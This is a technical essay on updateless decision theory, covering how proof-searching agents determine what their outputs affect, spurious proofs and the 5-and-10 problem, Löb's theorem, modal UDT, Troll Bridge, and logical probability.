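In the discussion of Slepnev's post, a commenter proposes a much simpler method, which is to replace every call to agent() in the world program with 1, run the program, do the same with 2, and pick whichever gives more. This works for Newcomb's problem as written above. Slepnev concedes that proof search adds little when the calls are easy to see, except that it will also detect a second function that provably returns the same value as agent().

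Nesov's example shows why that exception matters:

```
def world():
    box1 = 1000
    box2 = 0 if agent1() == 2 else 1000000
    return box2 + (box1 if agent2() == 2 else 0)
```

The agent knows its own code in a third form, agent3(), which doesn't appear in the world program, so a search for the agent's text would find nothing to replace. But if the agent can prove that agent1() and agent2() both equal agent3(), then agent3() = 1 implies that the world program returns 1,000,000, and agent3() = 2 implies that it returns 1,000, as before. The world program has no input and no visible connection to the agent, and its outcome depends on the agent's output only through what follows from the definitions of the two programs.

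Both equalities are necessary. If the agent can prove only that agent2() equals agent3(), it knows that taking both boxes adds 1,000 to whatever is in the closed box. It can't derive an exact payment for either action unless it can work out agent1() separately. An agent that works it out and finds the box full will take both boxes for the extra 1,000, which is the reasoning the example was meant to avoid.

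The search never requires the agent to divide the world into parts, choose a map or give an address. A proof may well single out agent1() and agent2(), but it can also derive the outcome from the premise in any other way. A commenter on *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* points out that the agent is never told where its copies are. If someone scrambles the world program into a provably equivalent one, the agent can prove the equivalence, unscramble the program and carry on.

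In the Prisoner's Dilemma, adding a comment to one copy of IsMeBot stops the two copies from cooperating. Two of Slepnev's agents with the same code and symmetric payoffs can prove that they return the same action, even if one has an added comment. They can then prove that cooperating gives each of them 2 and defecting gives each of them 1, so both cooperate. Slepnev thought that even slightly asymmetric payoffs would break this, because the two agents would no longer be solving the same problem. To predict the other's choice, each would have to prove that the other won't find a proof of a higher payoff, which again requires assuming consistency.

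### Running and depending in the test worlds

The table assumes a limit that allows a proof that A and B agree, but not a proof that A returns 1.

| World | A() = 1 implies | A() = 0 implies | Provable dependence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calling | 10 | 5 | yes |
| Rewritten | 10 | 5 | yes |
| Ignoring | 7 | 7 | no |
| Predicting | 10 | 10 | no |
| Constant | 10 | 10 | no |
| Counting | no payment | no payment | no |

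The stand-in agent may be too simple for such a limit to exist. To prove that A and B agree, we can show by induction that A's total after j passes, plus B's total after 1,000,000 − j passes, always equals B's final total. Setting j = 1,000,000 shows that the two final totals are equal. But an induction of about the same length proves the formula for the sum, and hence that A returns 1. For an agent that deliberates, a proof that a rewritten copy agrees with it could easily be much shorter than a proof of what it will decide.

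The ignoring world runs every one of A's steps, but its payment doesn't depend on them by the criterion, which is correct. (The premise that A returns something implies that A halts, so no separate proof of halting is necessary.) An agent can use the criterion to learn what its output changes, but not whether its computation takes place, since the criterion gives the same result for the ignoring and constant worlds.

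A world can also respond to how an agent computes, as in Soares's Heating Up game. Slepnev's algorithm is intended for worlds that respond only to the agent's return value. If a world can inspect source code or count processor cycles, it can single out any particular program and penalize it, so no agent does well in every world. The criterion can still be used to work out what each output of the current program implies, but not to discover that a program that computed less and returned the same output would have kept the prizes in Heating Up.

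Encryption more cleanly separates whether a world runs A from whether its outcome depends on A's output. Suppose a world runs an encrypted copy of A, decrypts the result and pays accordingly. If the encryption scheme always decrypts correctly, there may be a short proof that the decrypted result equals A's output for every key. The agent could then find the dependence without breaking the encryption, whereas mapping A's internal states to those of the encrypted copy would require the key. If the world destroys the key before anyone decrypts the result, jessicata would say the mind is still there, but the payment no longer depends on its output.

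The predicting world is the only surprising entry in the table, because its payment does depend on A's output in the ordinary sense. Its prediction is so easy to calculate that a proof of a few lines shows the payment is 10 without mentioning A, and it follows that A() = 0 implies a payment of 10. A longer proof could connect the prediction to A and derive a payment of 5 from A() = 0. But since the payment is provably 10, this would also prove that A doesn't return 0, and A() = 0 would then imply any statement at all.

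### When the agent can predict the predictor

*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* works out two versions of this situation for predictors that search for proofs about the agent. They use two sets of axioms, Peano arithmetic and ZFC (the standard axioms of set theory). ZFC is stronger and can prove that everything Peano arithmetic proves is true.

In the first version, the predictor searches proofs in Peano arithmetic until it finds one that shows what the agent does, and fills the closed box if the agent takes only that box. The agent searches ZFC proofs up to a fixed length. It looks first for a proof that some action pays $1,001,000, then $1,000,000, then $1,000, then $0, and takes the action in the first proof it finds. ZFC has a short proof that the agent takes one box exactly when Peano arithmetic proves that it does. If Peano arithmetic proves that the agent takes one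 box, then it does, because the theorems of Peano arithmetic are true. If the agent takes one box, Peano arithmetic proves it, because the agent's search is finite and can be written out as a proof. Taking one box therefore implies that the predictor finds its proof and fills the box. The agent finds no proof of $1,001,000, proves that taking one box pays $1,000,000, and takes it.

This predictor never calls the agent's code, but the contents of the box provably depend on the agent. It is less clear whether the predictor runs the agent, because the proof it finds may be a complete record of the agent's search.

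The second version swaps the two searches, so the predictor has the stronger axioms and a length limit, while the agent has weaker axioms and no limit. The agent can write out the predictor's entire search and see whether the box is full. If the box is full, the agent proves that taking both boxes pays $1,001,000 and takes both. If the box is empty, taking only that box pays nothing, so the agent again takes both. The predictor can quickly prove that the agent will take both boxes, so it leaves the box empty and the agent gets $1,000.

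From the agent's point of view, the prediction is a fixed fact that its action can't change, as in the predicting world. One commenter on *Another attempt to explain UDT* accepts this and compares such a predictor to a rock. Another replies that the prediction is independent of the action only in UDT's sense of dependence, and that the dispute is about whether this is the right sense for making decisions. Thirteen years later, a commenter argues that the predictor is nothing like a rock because it reasons about the agent, working out that the agent will simulate it and then take both boxes whatever the prediction was. This commenter considers the problem still open.

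I find the rock comparison unconvincing.

An agent too slow to simulate the predictor could get the $1 million, so this agent's extra computing power has cost it $999,000. A criterion for what an agent can affect should not lead to worse decisions as the agent gets better at reasoning.

### Doing without a bridge rule

The difficulty that *Naturalized induction* raises for evidential and causal decision theory doesn't affect logical decision theories such as UDT, in which the agent reasons about the output of its algorithm. Slepnev's search, for example, avoids the difficulty because it doesn't have to identify which part of a history is the agent's camera or hand.

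In the comments, Dai pointed to earlier discussions of how UDT avoids the problem. Oesterheld had not seen them but already knew that UDT needs no bridge in this sense. They disagreed mostly about why people had abandoned evidential decision theory. Oesterheld thought the main reason was medical Newcomb problems, in which an action is a symptom of a disease but doesn't cause it, and he did not think this was a good reason. He acknowledged that trying to avoid naturalized induction might lead to the same theories.

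The agent needs no bridge rule for its beliefs about consequences, but its preferences can still require one. This doesn't show up in the test worlds because each one returns a payment, and a history of particles and fields contains no such number. If an agent wants its own experiences to be pleasant, or its own reward signal to be high, its utility function has to specify which events in the history are those experiences or that signal.

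In *Where do selfish values come from?*, Dai lists three ways to build a selfish agent:

- It can value its own perceptions directly, as AIXI does.
- It can be a UDT agent whose fixed utility function includes a description of the agent, detailed enough to pick it out.
- It can start by caring about everyone and, after each observation, stop caring about anyone who hasn't made the same observation.

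The first and third kinds refuse to pay in counterfactual mugging, and they also have trouble with copying. Suppose somebody is about to copy an agent and then offer one of the copies a choice between 1 unit of pleasure for itself and 2 units for the other copy. Before the copying, an agent that values its own perceptions wants the chosen copy to pick the 2 units, since it could become either copy, but the chosen copy will then take the 1 unit for itself. The original agent would therefore want to change its values before being copied. The UDT agent avoids this conflict, but its utility function needs a rule for finding the agent in a world's history, and the proof search was supposed to make such a rule unnecessary.

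A commenter suggests that a pointer could replace the detailed description. A number stored on a computer can refer to a position in a file on the same machine, and it still refers to the same data if someone moves the machine. But the utility function would have to specify how to follow the pointer in every world program. Mistakes may also be harder to correct in a utility function than in a bridge rule, because evidence can count against a hypothesis with the wrong bridge rule, but a UDT agent can't learn from any observation that its fixed utility function points at the wrong thing.

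### Dependence without a short proof

If the axioms, notation and maximum proof length are fixed, provable dependence is decidable, because a program can check every string up to that length. The number of strings grows exponentially with the maximum length. With an alphabet of 64 symbols, there are about 4 × 10^180 strings of 100 symbols, and even the proofs for Newcomb's problem would probably be longer than that when written out in full. Slepnev agreed that the algorithm was completely impractical, and suggested an agent that accepts proofs from elsewhere, for example by reading books on game theory. Such an agent would only have to check proofs, which is fast, but somebody would still have to find them.

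For a world like ours, there may be no usable proof that the agent's output affects the outcome. Such a proof has to connect the physical laws and the starting state to a computer that appears only after an immense number of steps. Writing out the whole history would make this connection, but it would also prove which action the agent takes, and one could then vacuously prove that any other action leads to any outcome. The proof therefore has to leave the agent's decision open while specifying everything that leads from the decision to the outcome. Nobody has shown that such proofs exist at a manageable length for realistic physics, and where they don't, the criterion misses the dependence.

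Requiring the agent to prove an exact outcome causes a further problem. Slepnev describes a choice between $5 and $10, with an extra $1 in either case if anyone ever proves Peano arithmetic inconsistent. The $10 option is obviously better, but the agent can't prove an exact payment for either one. It could instead prove that the first pays $5 or $6 and the second pays $10 or $11, and compare the ranges, but this method fails when the ranges overlap. Suppose the first option pays $5, plus $6 if anyone ever proves P ≠ NP, and the second pays $10, plus $5 if anyone ever proves P = NP. The better choice then depends on how likely each proof is.

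Proof-based agents also have difficulty trusting their own later reasoning. By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" only for statements S that it can prove. This obstructed earlier work on agents that must prove that their successors will act well. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) instead study several versions of UDT that maximize expected utility, and sketch conditions under which such agents would keep their properties over time.

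## Spurious proofs and the rules that block them

Slepnev's proof search finds the correct payoff for the action the agent takes, but it can go wrong about the actions the agent rejects. A choice between 5 and 10 dollars is enough to show how:

```
def world():
    return 10 if agent() == 10 else 5
```

An agent that proves that taking the 5 pays 5 and taking the 10 pays 10 takes the 10. Now suppose it takes the 5. Then "the agent takes the 10" is false, and since a false statement implies anything, "if the agent takes the 10, the world pays 0" is true. If the agent finds a proof of this statement before it proves that taking the 10 pays 10, it compares 5 with 0 and takes the 5, which makes the statement true. The proof is valid, but the agent gets 5 dollars less than it could have. This is the 5-and-10 problem, and such a proof is called a spurious proof.

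*5-and-10*, a wiki entry last edited in March 2026, gives a version in everyday language. Someone who always takes the larger amount reasons that if they took the $5, it would have to be more than $10, so they should take the $5. In the entry's other version, the agent decides that it will never take the $5, infers that taking it would lead to any payoff, however large, and takes it. The argument from the soundness of Peano arithmetic rules out the second version for Slepnev's agent, because the agent would be acting on a false theorem. The argument doesn't rule out the first version, in which the false premise concerns the action not taken.

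So far we have two equally consistent stories, one in which the agent takes the 5 and one in which it takes the 10. To show that an agent can actually take the 5, we need a theorem that Martin Löb proved in 1955.

### Löb's theorem

By Löb's theorem, if Peano arithmetic proves the statement "if S is provable, then S is true", then it also proves S. It can therefore prove this statement only when S is already a theorem. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) emphasises that the condition is about what Peano arithmetic can prove about its own proofs, so our confidence in it from outside is irrelevant.

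Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Assume that Peano arithmetic proves "if S is provable, then S is true", and add "S is false" as a new axiom. The larger system proves that S has no proof in Peano arithmetic. It thereby proves its own consistency, because adding "S is false" causes a contradiction only if Peano arithmetic proves S. A consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency, so the larger system is inconsistent, and Peano arithmetic must prove S.

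The theorem matters here because some statements about agents come true if somebody proves them. Levine's example is FairBot, a player in the Prisoner's Dilemma that cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will. If there were a proof that two FairBots cooperate with each other, each would find the proof it needs and cooperate. This implication can be proved in Peano arithmetic from the two programs, so by Löb's theorem there is a proof that both cooperate, and they do. Duclaux and colleagues have since checked arguments of this kind in the proof language Lean. The self-fulfilling proof helps both FairBots, but the same reasoning can produce a proof that costs an agent money.

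### A supplier of valid proofs

Benja Fallenstein was the first to notice that spurious proofs are a problem for UDT, and others asked for a formal example. Posting as cousin_it (2012), in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, Slepnev described an agent that receives a proof from another program and checks it before acting:

```
def world():
    return 5 if agent(supplier()) == 1 else 10

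def agent(proof):
    found = check(proof)        # (a, u) if the proof shows that
    if found is not None:       # action a pays u and that any
        return found[0]         # other action pays at most u
    return other_method()
```

The statements in the proof refer to the supplier by name because a proof is too short to quote itself in full.

Let X be the statement "if the agent returns 1, the payoff is 5, and if it returns anything else, the payoff is at most 5". The second half looks false, since the payoff for any other action is 10. The supplier searches through all possible proofs until it finds a proof of X, then passes it to the agent.

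1. If X has a proof, the supplier finds one and the agent receives it.
2. The agent checks the proof, finds it valid and returns 1.
3. The world pays 5, so the first half of X is true. The second half is true because its premise is false.
4. Therefore, if X is provable, X is true. The first three steps only involve reading the programs, so Peano arithmetic can prove this conclusion.
5. By Löb's theorem, X is provable.

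The supplier therefore finds a proof, and the agent gets 5 when it could have had 10. Nesov comments that the supplier differs from an ordinary proof search only in ignoring honest proofs. In 2010 Slepnev had suggested that an agent could save time by accepting proofs from elsewhere, such as books on game theory. The supplier example shows that checking each proof is not enough, because whoever selects the proofs can steer the agent.

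The same thing can happen by accident. Suppose the world does a long calculation before it pays the 10. A genuine proof has to account for that calculation, while a spurious proof can skip it because it relies on the agent never taking that branch. If the agent looks first at actions that are likely to have short proofs, it may find the spurious proof first. Slepnev adds that if the long branch pays 0, the agent might choose correctly because of a spurious proof. Good results on simple problems are therefore weak evidence that a proof search is reliable.

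A commenter asked whether some world could mislead an agent that tries the shortest proofs first. Another commenter proposed several such worlds, but the discussion never produced a proof that withstood Slepnev's objections. The answer depends largely on how many symbols the self-fulfilling argument takes. Levine lists a version of this as an open problem: given a proof of k symbols that S is true if provable, how long can the shortest proof of S be? An explicit answer would give the length of proof that two FairBots with limited searches need to consider before they cooperate, and would help estimate how complicated an honest proof can become before a spurious one is shorter.

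Another suggestion in the same discussion was to give the agent a small chance of acting at random, so that it could never be certain that it would not take a given action. Slepnev replied that this brings back the problem of finding the agent's copies. In Newcomb's problem, the agent's computation occurs once in the prediction and once in the choice. If both occurrences use the same random number, whoever wrote the world program has already marked where the copies are. If they use independent numbers, a random choice to take one box is unrelated to the prediction, so the agent learns nothing from it about what its decision affects.

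### False dependence in the test worlds

In Slepnev's example, the payment does depend on the agent, and only the amounts in the spurious proof are wrong. A similar proof can make a world appear to depend on the agent when it doesn't. Suppose the world always pays 10, and the supplier looks for a proof of "if the agent returns 1, the world pays 10, and if it returns anything else, the world pays at most 5". If such a proof exists, the supplier can weaken "at most 5" to "at most 10" so that the agent accepts it. The agent then returns 1, which makes the statement true, and by Löb's theorem the proof exists. Under provable dependence, the agent's output then counts as changing the payment by at least 5, even though the world has no connection to the agent.

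The limit on proof length may not prevent this, although it was meant to. It excludes proofs that write out the agent's whole run, but the self-fulfilling proof only describes what the programs would do if a certain proof existed, so it may fall well within a limit that allows legitimate proofs. A search that stops at the first proof for each action can also miss a real dependence if it finds a spurious proof that the rejected action yields the same utility as the chosen one.

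An agent can avoid this problem by aiming for a fixed goal instead of the best action. Fallenstein (2013), in *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*, considers an agent that acts once it has proved that its action achieves such a goal, for example a payment of at least 7. The proof concerns only the action the agent takes, so the premise that it takes that action is true and the problem doesn't arise. But the agent never compares actions, so it never learns what depends on its choice. If it has a fallback action and switches only to an action that is provably better, a spurious proof that the fallback pays 1 can make it switch to a worse one.

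### Taking any action that the agent provably won't take

Nesov proposed a different remedy, which Slepnev used in the 2011 model of UDT with a halting oracle. The agent follows three steps:

1. If Peano arithmetic proves agent() ≠ a for some available action a, return a.
2. Otherwise, for each action a, find a payoff u such that Peano arithmetic proves agent() = a ⇒ world() = u.
3. Return the action with the highest payoff found.

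In the first step, known as playing chicken with the universe, the agent does the opposite of whatever anyone can prove about it. The name comes from the game in which two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses. Two lemmas show why the step works.

**Lemma 1.** Peano arithmetic does not prove agent() ≠ a for any available action a. If it did, the agent would return an action that it provably doesn't return, so Peano arithmetic would have proved something false.

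**Lemma 2.** For each action a, the statement agent() = a ⇒ world() = u is provable for at most one payoff u. If it were provable for two different payoffs, agent() = a would imply a contradiction, so agent() ≠ a would be provable, contrary to Lemma 1.

In the 5-and-10 world, there is a proof that taking the 10 pays 10. By Lemma 2, there is no proof that it pays 0, so the agent takes the 10. The length of the proofs and the order in which the agent examines them don't matter. If some action has no provable payoff, step 2 fails and the model yields no recommendation.

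The agent needs an oracle because it must determine whether a proof of any length exists. An ordinary program can search for a proof and stop when it finds one, but it will search forever if there is none. No method can avoid this in general. Peano arithmetic proves "q halts" exactly when q halts, so a program that could always decide whether a statement has a proof would solve the halting problem. One level of oracle is still within the limit Leike and Hutter set.

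Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with known search order*, finds the remedy unsatisfactory because the agent deliberately sabotages its knowledge of itself. It is also unclear whether an agent that could edit its own code would keep the first step, and the rule does not carry over neatly to agents that use probabilities. In the obvious version, the agent takes any action that has probability zero, but in one framework this might only raise the action's probability to an infinitesimal.

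The rule is also limited as a way to locate an agent, because it changes the agent but not the test for dependence. Both lemmas fail for the stand-in agent A, which just adds up its numbers, because Peano arithmetic proves that A never returns 0. If proofs can have any length, A still appears to control every world that halts.

### The order and length of the search

Benson-Tilsen also shows that a search can go wrong without a malicious supplier, if the agent knows enough about the order in which it will find proofs. Suppose the agent knows that if there is a proof that taking the 10 pays 0, it will find that proof before any other about the 10. The following argument then works in Peano arithmetic. If the agent provably takes the 5, it provably doesn't take the 10, so there is a proof that taking the 10 pays 0. The agent finds that proof first, compares 0 with 5 and takes the 5. Peano arithmetic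 therefore proves that if "the agent takes the 5" is provable, it is true, and by Löb's theorem it also proves that the agent takes the 5. An agent that doesn't know this about its search order can't complete the argument.

To find out which orders of checking payoffs are safe, Benson-Tilsen gives the agent a halting oracle and a list of possible payoffs for each action. The agent goes down each list and keeps the first payoff for which a proof exists. It always keeps either the true payoff or the first one on the list. If a false payoff has a proof, that proof and the proof of the true payoff together show that the agent won't take the action. Every payoff on the list then has a proof, so the agent keeps the first.

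The agent therefore takes the 5 if the first payoff listed for the 10 is lower than both 5 and the first payoff listed for the 5. Otherwise, ignoring ties, it takes the 10.

| First payoff tried for taking the 5 | First payoff tried for taking the 10 | What the agent takes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | the 5 |
| 0 | 3 | the 10 |
| 5 | 7 | the 10 |
| 10 | 10 | the 10 |

In the second row, the self-fulfilling argument leads to the right decision only by luck, by proving that the agent won't take the 5. Benson-Tilsen proves that an agent that knows only its actions and the possible payoffs is guaranteed the best result if its proof search tries the highest possible payoff first for every action. If the agent could prove that it won't take some action, it could also prove that this action pays the maximum. It would then choose an action that had been credited with the maximum, and since Peano arithmetic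 is sound, that action really would pay it. Searching from the best payoff down therefore protects the agent from spurious proofs, as playing chicken does.

Slepnev also found a version that doesn't need an oracle. The agent searches until it has a proven payoff for every action, and notes the length L of the longest proof it used. It then searches all proofs up to a far greater length, such as 10^L, for a proof that it won't take some action, and takes that action if it finds one. Suppose it first found a spurious proof that the 10 pays 0. The correct proof that the 10 pays 10 is short enough to turn up in the longer search, and the two together prove that the agent doesn't take the 10. The agent would then take the 10, contradicting that proof, so it can't have found the spurious one. The argument requires the correct proof to fit within the longer search, so it could fail in a world with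 a long enough calculation in one branch. Even a search up to length L takes exponential time.

### Modal UDT

Provability logic lets us calculate what an oracle agent does without having the oracle. It adds one symbol to ordinary logic, □, where □S means "Peano arithmetic proves S". *From halting oracles to modal logic* explains how to translate the agent and the world into formulas of provability logic. The world can run the agent, so its formula may refer to the agent's action directly. The agent can only reason about the world, so its formula refers to the world only inside boxes. In this version of the theory, known as modal UDT, the agent looks for a proof that some action leads to the best outcome, then for a proof that some action leads to the second best, and so on, and acts on the first proof it finds.

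The two formulas refer to each other, but a theorem of provability logic guarantees a unique solution when all the agent's references are inside boxes. The solution has no self-reference, and we can compute whether it is true. At level 0, we count every statement "S is provable" as true, as if Peano arithmetic were inconsistent. At each later level, we count "S is provable" as true if S held at all earlier levels. After finitely many levels the answers stop changing, and the final answers are correct for ordinary arithmetic. Here is the calculation for the 5-and-10 world, with an agent that considers taking the 5 before it considers taking the 10.

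| Level | Is "taking the 5 pays 10" provable? | Is "taking the 10 pays 10" provable? | What the agent takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | yes | yes | the 5 |
| 1 | no | yes | the 10 |
| 2 and above | no | yes | the 10 |

At level 0 the agent took the 5 and got 5, so "taking the 5 pays 10" was false there and doesn't count as provable at any later level. The agent therefore takes the 10. Toy problems like this are decidable because they involve only a few formulas with finitely many nested boxes. This doesn't make dependence decidable for arbitrary world programs, which have no such short description.

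Fallenstein proved that modal UDT is optimal in a limited sense. The theorem covers problems in which the outcome provably depends only on the agent's action, not on how it decides. For every such problem, there is a true statement φ such that modal UDT gets the best outcome any agent can get if it searches for proofs in Peano arithmetic with φ as an extra axiom. For example, φ can be a list of the outcomes that each action leads to. With that axiom, the agent can prove that the best action leads to the best outcome. It can't stop earlier at a proof that some action leads to an even better outcome, because all its axioms are true.

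This choice of φ makes the theorem look almost trivial, since it gives the agent the answer. *Improving the modal UDT optimality result* proves the more useful result that modal UDT does at least as well as any rival theory if modal UDT's axioms can prove what the rival does and what it gets. According to a comment there, a special list of axioms isn't necessary, and a strong enough axiom about consistency will do. Such axioms come from a series of systems, each of which adds the statement that the previous one is consistent.

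However, the axiom has to suit the problem. For any fixed version of modal UDT, one can build a world that computes what that version would do, then gives the second-best prize to any agent that does the same and the best prize to any agent that does something else. A version with stronger axioms can win the best prize in that world, but one can design another world to defeat the stronger version.

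The theorem also doesn't cover worlds containing a predictor that works by proof. For example, one world might reward the agent only if Peano arithmetic proves that the agent presses a button, and another only if Peano arithmetic proves that the agent doesn't. No single theory of this modal kind earns the reward in both. If Peano arithmetic were inconsistent, all the theory's proof searches would succeed in both worlds, so the agent would do the same thing in each. A proof in Peano arithmetic that the agent acts differently in the two worlds would therefore prove that Peano arithmetic is consistent, and Gödel's theorem rules out such a proof. *PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT* examines a version of the theory that uses stronger axioms for each successive search, and finds a world with a predictor in which this version does worse than an agent that always takes the same action.

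### When the agent can simulate its predictor

A predictor that the agent can simulate is a harder case, because it involves no vacuous implication. Gary Drescher described the problem informally. In the formal version, the agent that takes both boxes and gets only $1,000 has proved that taking one box pays nothing, and there is no competing proof that it pays a million. The search finds a single payoff for each action, as Lemma 2 requires, but the result is still poor.

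In the comments on *agents that can predict their newcomb predictor*, one reader points out that the agent's axioms don't establish that the predictor's axioms are consistent, so it may be right to take both boxes. The reader still worries that the agent is so sure of the result of taking one box, and would be less worried if it had found proofs of both payoffs, or of neither.

A predictor with limited time causes a related problem. Suppose it runs the agent for N steps and predicts that the agent will take both boxes if it hasn't finished by then. An agent with a halting oracle gets answers instantly, so it finishes in time and takes one box if N is reasonably large. Without the oracle, the agent has to search through proofs. If N is a random number near 2^1000, it takes about 1,000 bits to write down. Any proof about the world must include the world program, which contains N, so the agent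 has to search through proofs more than 1,000 bits long. That takes more than 2^1000 steps, so the predictor stops before the agent finishes. If N is vast but has a short definition, such as a tower of exponents, an agent that keeps track of its own running time can finish in time.

*Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* suggests that the agent should choose its policy early in its reasoning, before it knows enough to work out the prediction. It can then still believe that the prediction and its choice are correlated. Someone has to decide how early this should happen. The proposal also replaces proofs with probabilities for mathematical statements.

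### Problems that punish the blocking rule

*Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) describes a dilemma for an agent that finds a proof that it will take a certain action. If the agent goes along with the proof, spurious proofs can control it. If it is willing to defy the proof, it is vulnerable to *Troll Bridge*, a problem devised by Sam Eisenstat.

The agent wants to cross a bridge. Crossing safely pays 10 and staying behind pays 0. A troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses for a bad reason, which in the first version means that the agent crosses and Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. The payoff is then −10. The agent takes the action with the highest payoff it can prove. Here is the argument, which the agent can carry out itself:

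1. Suppose that the agent crosses, and that it can prove that crossing pays −10.
2. It only crosses if it has also found a proof that crossing pays 10 or 0, since it can prove that staying pays 0.
3. Peano arithmetic has then proved two different payoffs for an action that the agent takes, so it is inconsistent and the troll blows up the bridge.
4. Therefore, if "crossing pays −10" is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem it is provable.

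The agent doesn't cross. That is defensible for an agent that acts only on proofs, because it can't prove that its own axioms are consistent. More strangely, it has proved that crossing would make the bridge explode. If we read this proof as showing what depends on what, the consistency of arithmetic seems to depend on whether the agent crosses.

One commenter thinks it is sane to reason that if I cross, I must have proved that I'm consistent, which means that I'm inconsistent, so I had better not cross. The reply compares this to chess, where a player judging a move has to work out what it leads to without first assuming that only a mad player would make it. Otherwise the player might reject a good move as mad when only their rejecting it makes it mad. I think the reply is right about what dependence should mean, whether or not staying is the right decision.

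Assigning probabilities doesn't solve the problem. In another version, the agent maximises expected payoff but plays chicken, crossing if it gives crossing probability zero. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses for that reason. A similar argument makes the agent certain that crossing ends in an explosion. It stays behind even if the explosion would reduce its payoff by only 0.000001, because it sees no chance of crossing safely. Occasionally crossing at random doesn't help either if the troll also punishes random crossings.

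Troll Bridge was originally aimed at Scott Garrabrant's proposal to trust an implication if the opposite implication has no proof of similar length. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* uses a world where action 2 pays 5, and action 1 pays 10 if Peano arithmetic is consistent and 0 if it isn't. The agent takes action 1 only if it finds a proof of at most n symbols that action 1 pays 10. Any such proof must be longer than n, because the agent would have acted on a shorter one. But a proof that action 1 pays 0 has a length that grows only logarithmically with n, so comparing lengths favours the wrong answer, that action 1 pays 0. This short proof assumes that the agent takes action 1 and infers that its search must have succeeded, reasoning backwards from an effect to its cause. In a causal model one would cut that connection before supposing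 a different action, but nobody knows in general where to make the cut in a mathematical proof.

One could also change the logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) presents two logics of belief in which Löb's theorem can't be derived. The usual derivation needs three principles: if an agent believes an implication and its premise, it believes the conclusion; if it believes something, it believes that it believes it; and it believes every theorem. The corresponding principles hold for provability in Peano arithmetic, so an agent that adopted one of these logics could no longer treat its beliefs as proofs in Peano arithmetic. Without Löb's theorem, two FairBots could also no longer use it to prove that they cooperate.

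*My Current Take on Counterfactuals* looks for an agent that crosses the bridge while still giving probability 1 to whatever it has proved. It notes that an agent can pass easily by using counterfactuals that don't come from conditioning on its own action. Such an agent then needs another source for its counterfactuals.

### An outside observer

*A different angle on UDT* considers dependence from outside the agent. It asks which action available to the agent is best, given descriptions of the agent and its environment, whatever algorithm the agent uses. Answering this requires settling what counts as an agent, how to find it in the environment, what it observes and what it could have done. The post sets these problems aside, takes the agent's available strategies as given, and defines an observer called GlobalUDT. This observer goes through the outcomes from best to worst, looks for a strategy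 that provably leads to each one, and returns the first strategy it finds.

GlobalUDT gives the right answer when applied to UDT itself, because its search order blocks harmful spurious proofs, but it can fail badly when applied to other agents. The post's example is an agent that always returns "Low" in a world where the payoff is 3 for "Hi", 2 for "Med" and 1 for "Low". Peano arithmetic proves that the agent returns neither "Hi" nor "Med", so it also proves that if the agent returns either one, the payoff is 3. GlobalUDT outputs whichever of the two it checks first, which may be "Med".

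The search works for UDT only because predicting UDT requires knowing that Peano arithmetic is consistent, which an observer limited to Peano arithmetic can't prove. An observer using the stronger axioms of set theory would give bad advice to a UDT agent that reasons in Peano arithmetic. Provable dependence is therefore relative to the observer's axioms as well as to the agent and the world, and it becomes less reliable as the observer gets better at predicting the agent. This is a problem for anyone who wants to look for an agent from outside, for instance to find out what a known program controls in a world that contains it.

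The post's author doubts that the question "what if a program that always returns Low returned Hi?" has a definite meaning without more context. One example in the comments is a world that refers to two such programs with the same code. Changing only the first, only the second, or both leads to three different outcomes, and the author sees no objective sense in which one of them is correct.

More recent work by Meulemans and colleagues tests for equilibrium by using an agreed rule, rather than a logical derivation, to work out what would happen if one agent behaved differently. The rule states how the agents' policies may be related. With two copies of the same program, one can specify that both change together, and mutual cooperation in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma can then be an equilibrium. But to specify that relation, one must already know which parts of the world share the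 agent's computation.

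## Dependence measured by logical probability

For most world programs, an agent will find no short proof either of what its output leads to or that its output makes no difference. Slepnev's search then falls back on a default action, even when the agent has good grounds for an estimate, for example that a rough predictor will probably match its choice. Wei Dai's original version of UDT allowed for such cases because it used beliefs from the mathematical intuition subroutine and didn't require proofs.

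Those beliefs would have to be probabilities of mathematical statements, and ordinary probability theory doesn't allow uncertainty about mathematics. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) gives the example of the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, "1 + 1 = 2" implies it, because anything implies a true statement. A statement can't be more probable than what it implies, so a perfect Bayesian has to be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. A reasoner that hasn't calculated the digit needs logical probabilities, which can break this rule until the reasoner finds the proof.

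A reasoner who breaks the rule carelessly reaches absurd conclusions. *Logical Uncertainty* gives the example of a bet on whether the googolth digit of π is odd, where the reasoner assigns probability 1/2 to "odd" and 1/2 to "even". One of these claims is false, and a false statement implies anything, including that the reasoner wins $1 billion. The bet therefore seems to be worth at least $500 million. The mistake is to treat the false claim as possible while also using its falsehood to derive the prize.

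### Random labels without short contradictions

Benja Fallenstein proposed a probability that avoids this by putting one limit on all reasoning, and Kosoy adopted it in *Intelligence Metrics with Naturalized Induction using UDT*, the post that introduced the innate model. Toss a fair coin for every sentence of a formal system such as Peano arithmetic, and label the sentence true or false accordingly. If the labels contain a contradiction of at most D symbols, toss all the coins again, and repeat until they don't. The probability of a sentence s at depth D is the chance that it ends up with the label "true":

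P_D(s) = P_0(s | no contradiction of length ≤ D),

where P_0 gives every sentence probability 1/2, independently of the others.

The three sentences X, Y and "Y implies X" can be labelled true or false in eight ways, all equally likely at first. Labelling X false and the other two true is a contradiction. Once D is large enough to include this contradiction, seven labellings remain. X is true in four of them, so its probability rises from 0.5 to about 0.57.

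If s has a short enough proof, every remaining labelling makes it true, so its probability is 1, and if its negation has one, its probability is 0. A sentence of more than D symbols can't appear in any contradiction of that length, so its probability stays at exactly 1/2. At a depth where neither parity has been refuted, the false one doesn't yet imply everything, so the bet on π is no longer a problem.

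Only finitely many sentences can appear in a contradiction of at most D symbols, so a program can calculate P_D by counting labellings. This is infeasible in practice, because an alphabet of 64 symbols gives about 10^18 strings of ten symbols, and each additional sentence doubles the number of labellings.
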